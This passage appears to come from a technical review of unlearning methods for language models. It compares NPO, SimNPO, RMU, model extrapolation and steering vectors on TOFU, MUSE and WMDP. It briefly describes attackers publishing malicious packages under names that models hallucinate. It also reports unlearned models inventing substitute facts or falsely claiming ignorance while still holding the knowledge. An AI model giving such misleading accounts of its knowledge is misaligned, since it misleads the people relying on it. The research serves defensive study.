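In *LLM Ghostbusters*, Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026) apply it to a security problem in generated code. Language models sometimes tell programmers to install software packages that don't exist. An attacker can publish malicious code under the invented name and wait for a person or coding agent to install it.

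The researchers use a detector to separate real package names from invented ones in each generated answer. Tokens in invented names get the NPO loss. Tokens in real names get ordinary training, which makes them more likely. All other tokens, including the surrounding code, get ordinary training at a reduced weight to keep their probabilities from drifting.

They also don't start from a fixed forget set. They sample answers from the current model, find the invented names, train against them, then rewrite the prompts and sample again. If suppressing one invented name makes another more likely, the next round can catch it, which makes this loop a natural answer to squeezing. (Spracklen and colleagues designed it to reach prompts the model had not seen in training.)

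The method reduced the rate of invented packages by 88 percent on unseen variations of the prompts, without hurting performance on standard coding benchmarks. The model's output distribution changed mainly on text about packages. Because the method combines token selection, a bounded loss, replacement with real names, and the search loop, we can't tell how much each contributed. Package names are also an unusually easy case, because a program can look them up, whereas there is no way to look up which words in a biography are sensitive.

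Zhou and colleagues' runs on TOFU come closer to separating the effect of token choice from that of the loss. Plain NPO lowered the model's utility by 0.65, and restricting NPO to the selected words reduced that drop by only about 0.09. Most of the improvement came from the ordinary training on general words and the loss on raw logits.

Those runs, however, had no retain term on other text. In Zhai and colleagues' table, where NPO kept a utility of about 0.6, Zhou and colleagues' full method had no advantage in utility on either model, though it forgot better on one and equally well on the other. Selecting the words seems to add little once something else protects ordinary language, at least by TOFU's measures. PALU does better while selecting still fewer words, but it also uses a different loss and a KL penalty, so the improvement may not come from the selection.

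Choosing which text to suppress is a source of error. Zhou and colleagues criticise an earlier method whose classifier picked out whole sentences based on keywords such as "college" instead of what the person had asked to have removed. They also report that even a crude rule that exempts only function words, such as "the" and "is", improves utility.

### What suppressed models say instead

Gu and colleagues ask whether an unlearned model is honest about what it no longer knows. On the forget set, they count a model as dishonest if it confidently reconstructs the forgotten fact, invents a substitute, or admits ignorance once but not when asked again. They tested nine methods from three families: methods that train refusals, methods that scramble the model's internal representations of the forget texts, and methods based on gradient ascent, including NPO and SimNPO.

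One of their examples concerns Vioxx, a painkiller that its maker withdrew because of cardiovascular risks. After unlearning with RMU, which scrambles representations, the model made up a description of the drug, and after NPO it produced abnormal repeated tokens. The made-up description is probably more dangerous, because a reader can't tell that anything is wrong.

Refusal is measured by the rejection rate, the share of questions about hazardous biology that the model declines in the first round. The model is then asked a follow-up to each question it declined, and the rate is multiplied by the share it declines again. A model that declines 60 of 100 questions, and then declines again on 30 of those 60, scores 0.6 after the first round and 0.3 after the second.

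Methods based on gradient ascent and on scrambling had poor rejection rates, even when the prompt strongly reminded the model that it could decline. The refusal-trained model declined often, but its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the same subject stayed high, so it still had much of the knowledge. Gu and colleagues call this a spurious "I don't know". In their preliminary experiments, refusal training mostly taught the model to link particular trigger phrases to that answer, and it failed on reworded questions.

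None of the nine methods met all of Gu and colleagues' criteria, though RMU did best overall. Their own method, ReVa, starts from a model already unlearned with RMU and trains its internal representations towards a direction associated with refusing. After two rounds, ReVa's rejection rate was nearly double that of the second-best method, and it improved honesty on retained topics. The order probably matters, since ReVa trains refusal after most of the knowledge has gone.

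Bounded losses do no more than gradient ascent to make a model honest by this standard, because they too specify only what the model should stop saying. Honesty on the forgotten topic is also a different goal from the one in TOFU, where the ideal is a model that was never trained on the author profiles. Such a model may well make up an answer when asked about those authors.

### The methods under one protocol

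Comparisons between papers are unreliable because each team tunes its own method most carefully. OpenUnlearning, a framework published by Dorna and colleagues in 2025, runs different methods with shared code and metrics. Li and colleagues used it on TOFU, MUSE and WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge. They tuned every method, and all the methods in their tables include some protection for retained text.

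The table gives their results for forgetting 10 percent of TOFU's authors. The forgetting score combines four measures, including the truth ratio and the probability of paraphrased answers, and a higher score means the model has forgotten more. The utility score combines TOFU's model utility with fluency on questions about the forgotten authors.

| Training | Forgetting, 1B | Utility, 1B | Forgetting, 8B | Utility, 8B |
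|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.09 | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.73 |
| Gradient ascent and retain term | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Weighted gradient ascent | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.70 |
| NPO | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| SimNPO | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.72 |
| RMU | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| Li and colleagues, token level | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Li and colleagues, sequence level | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
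| Never trained on the forget set | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.75 |

NPO beats gradient ascent with a retain term on both scores, by a wide margin on the larger model. On forgetting, it also matches the model that was never trained on the authors, although Li and colleagues' language-model judge rated the NPO model's answers as too close to the originals. Metrics based on probabilities and exact wording evidently miss some of the similarity in meaning that such a judge detects.

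SimNPO kept the most utility because it forgot the least, which contradicts its designers' finding that it forgets at least as well as NPO. The hyperparameter search may partly explain the discrepancy, since Li and colleagues list several retain weights among the settings they tried for NPO but none for SimNPO. Their own sequence-level method beats NPO by only 0.01 to 0.03 on the harmonic mean of the two scores at this forget-set size, and by 0.03 to 0.07 when the model has to forget 5 percent of the authors.

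On WMDP, with Zephyr-7B, the bound made almost no difference. Every method brought accuracy on hazardous biology down from 64 percent to between 26 and 29 percent, close to guessing. General knowledge, measured by MMLU, fell from 58 percent to 43 with gradient ascent and a retain term, and to 44 with either NPO or SimNPO. It fell only to 55 percent with RMU, which doesn't directly lower the probability of any text, and to 54 with the sequence-level method.

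Results on MUSE-News are similar. NPO scored 0.33 on facts from the forgotten articles and 0.47 on facts to keep, while gradient ascent with a retain term scored 0.35 and 0.46. For each method, Li and colleagues chose the best of ten checkpoints saved during training. With that kind of early stopping, a bounded loss has almost no advantage, because its main benefit is to make the stopping time less critical.

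A model can also score too low on the material it was meant to forget. On MUSE-Books, where the model has to forget the Harry Potter novels, Li and colleagues' methods scored 0 on knowledge of the books and 0.38 to 0.39 on the knowledge the model should keep. SimNPO scored 0.30 and 0.60. Li and colleagues describe SimNPO's forgetting as far from complete, but its scores were much closer than theirs to those of a model never trained on the books, which scored 0.30 and 0.69.

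### Memorising in order to forget

The strongest challenge to all of these losses is to stop lowering likelihoods altogether. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?*, train the model to memorise the forget set even better, using ordinary gradient descent and a KL penalty that holds its predictions on retained text in place. Then they move the weights the other way. If $\theta_{\text{ref}}$ are the original weights and $\theta_{\text{mem}}$ the weights after memorising, the forgetting model is

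$$\theta_{\text{for}} = \theta_{\text{ref}} + \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{ref}} - \theta_{\text{mem}}),$$

where $\alpha$ sets how far to go. They call this model extrapolation. It builds on earlier work with task vectors, which found that subtracting the weight change from a round of fine-tuning makes a model worse at that task.

For one small step of plain gradient descent, extrapolation is identical to gradient ascent, because reversing a descent step gives an ascent step. Over a longer run the two differ, because the memorising loss cannot fall below zero and its gradient shrinks as it gets close, which keeps the weight change moderate.

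In the toy vocabulary, if the model memorises "Historical" for 100 units of time, the word's logit rises by about 2.1, while those of "Romance" and "Crime" fall by about 1.3 and 0.7. Reversing the change at $\alpha = 2$ gives probabilities of 0.007 for "Historical", 0.90 for "Romance" and 0.10 for "Crime". Gradient ascent, stopped at the same point, gives "Romance" 0.97 and "Crime" 0.02. Extrapolation spreads the probability a little more evenly, though most of it still goes to the leading competitor. It also has no built-in lower limit on the probability of "Historical", which falls to about eight in a million at $\alpha = 4$.

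Huang and colleagues tested the method on TOFU, with these results for Llama-2-7B. Word overlap is measured as before. The last version of extrapolation averages the forgetting model over training.

| Training | Forget quality | Model utility | Overlap, forgotten authors | Overlap, retained authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.000 | 0.635 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.014 | 0.633 | 0.49 | 0.90 |
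| NPO | 0.007 | 0.632 | 0.46 | 0.90 |
| SimNPO | 0.017 | 0.645 | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| Task vector | 0.007 | 0.634 | 0.45 | 0.98 |
| Extrapolation, α = 4 | 0.063 | 0.650 | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| Extrapolation, α = 8 | 0.032 | 0.642 | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| Extrapolation, averaged | 0.068 | 0.653 | 0.44 | 0.98 |
| Never trained on the forget set | 1.000 | 0.627 | 0.41 | 0.98 |

The gain on retained authors is the most convincing result. Extrapolation kept overlap on them at 0.97 with α = 4 and at 0.98 with averaging, while gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO lowered it to between 0.90 and 0.92. At α = 8, extrapolation also lowered it to 0.90. The plain task vector kept it at 0.98, so the benefit seems to come from reversing a memorising step, not from anything Huang and colleagues added.

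Extrapolation only just passed the 0.05 threshold for forget quality. Three baselines not shown in the table, including DPO, also passed, each at 0.054. NPO's forget quality of 0.007 is far below the 0.63 in Zhai and colleagues' table, so the scores can be compared only within each paper.

The experiment doesn't really test the claim that extrapolation avoids collapse, because nothing in the table collapsed. Even gradient ascent kept a utility of 0.633. Huang and colleagues also prove that training by gradient descent converges without collapse, but the theorem concerns the memorising model. Developers would release the extrapolated model, whose weights training never reaches. They argue that the extrapolated model stays well behaved because large models are roughly linear near their current weights. That approximation becomes less reliable as $\alpha$ grows, and utility fell slightly at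 $\alpha = 8$.

### Steering vectors

The experiments above all changed a model's weights, and each check works differently for a steering vector. A vector added just before the output layer applies the same shift in every context. This damages the answer about the town's Historical Society, but it also suppresses any rewording that uses the token "Historical", which weight unlearning does not guarantee. A paraphrase that avoids the token, such as "novels set in past centuries", would still get through.

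Token selection should help when training a vector, because penalising only "Historical" removes the output rows for ordinary words such as "writes" from the gradient. This changes the vector's direction as well as its length. The vector still acts at every position, so a KL penalty on unrelated prompts is needed to keep it from changing the model's outputs there. A flattening loss like PALU's would also suit a vector, because it has a reachable minimum and so doesn't keep pushing the vector to grow.

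The steering counterpart of extrapolation is to train a vector to promote the unwanted content and then subtract it. Researchers have done this for years. The RePS experiments tested suppression this way, and a written instruction was better than the vectors at keeping a concept out. Those experiments included no vector trained by gradient ascent, so they don't show which way of training is better. A practical advantage of subtraction is that the engineer can try the finished vector at several strengths, check rewordings, other prompts and fluency at each one, and choose the weakest that works, without retraining.
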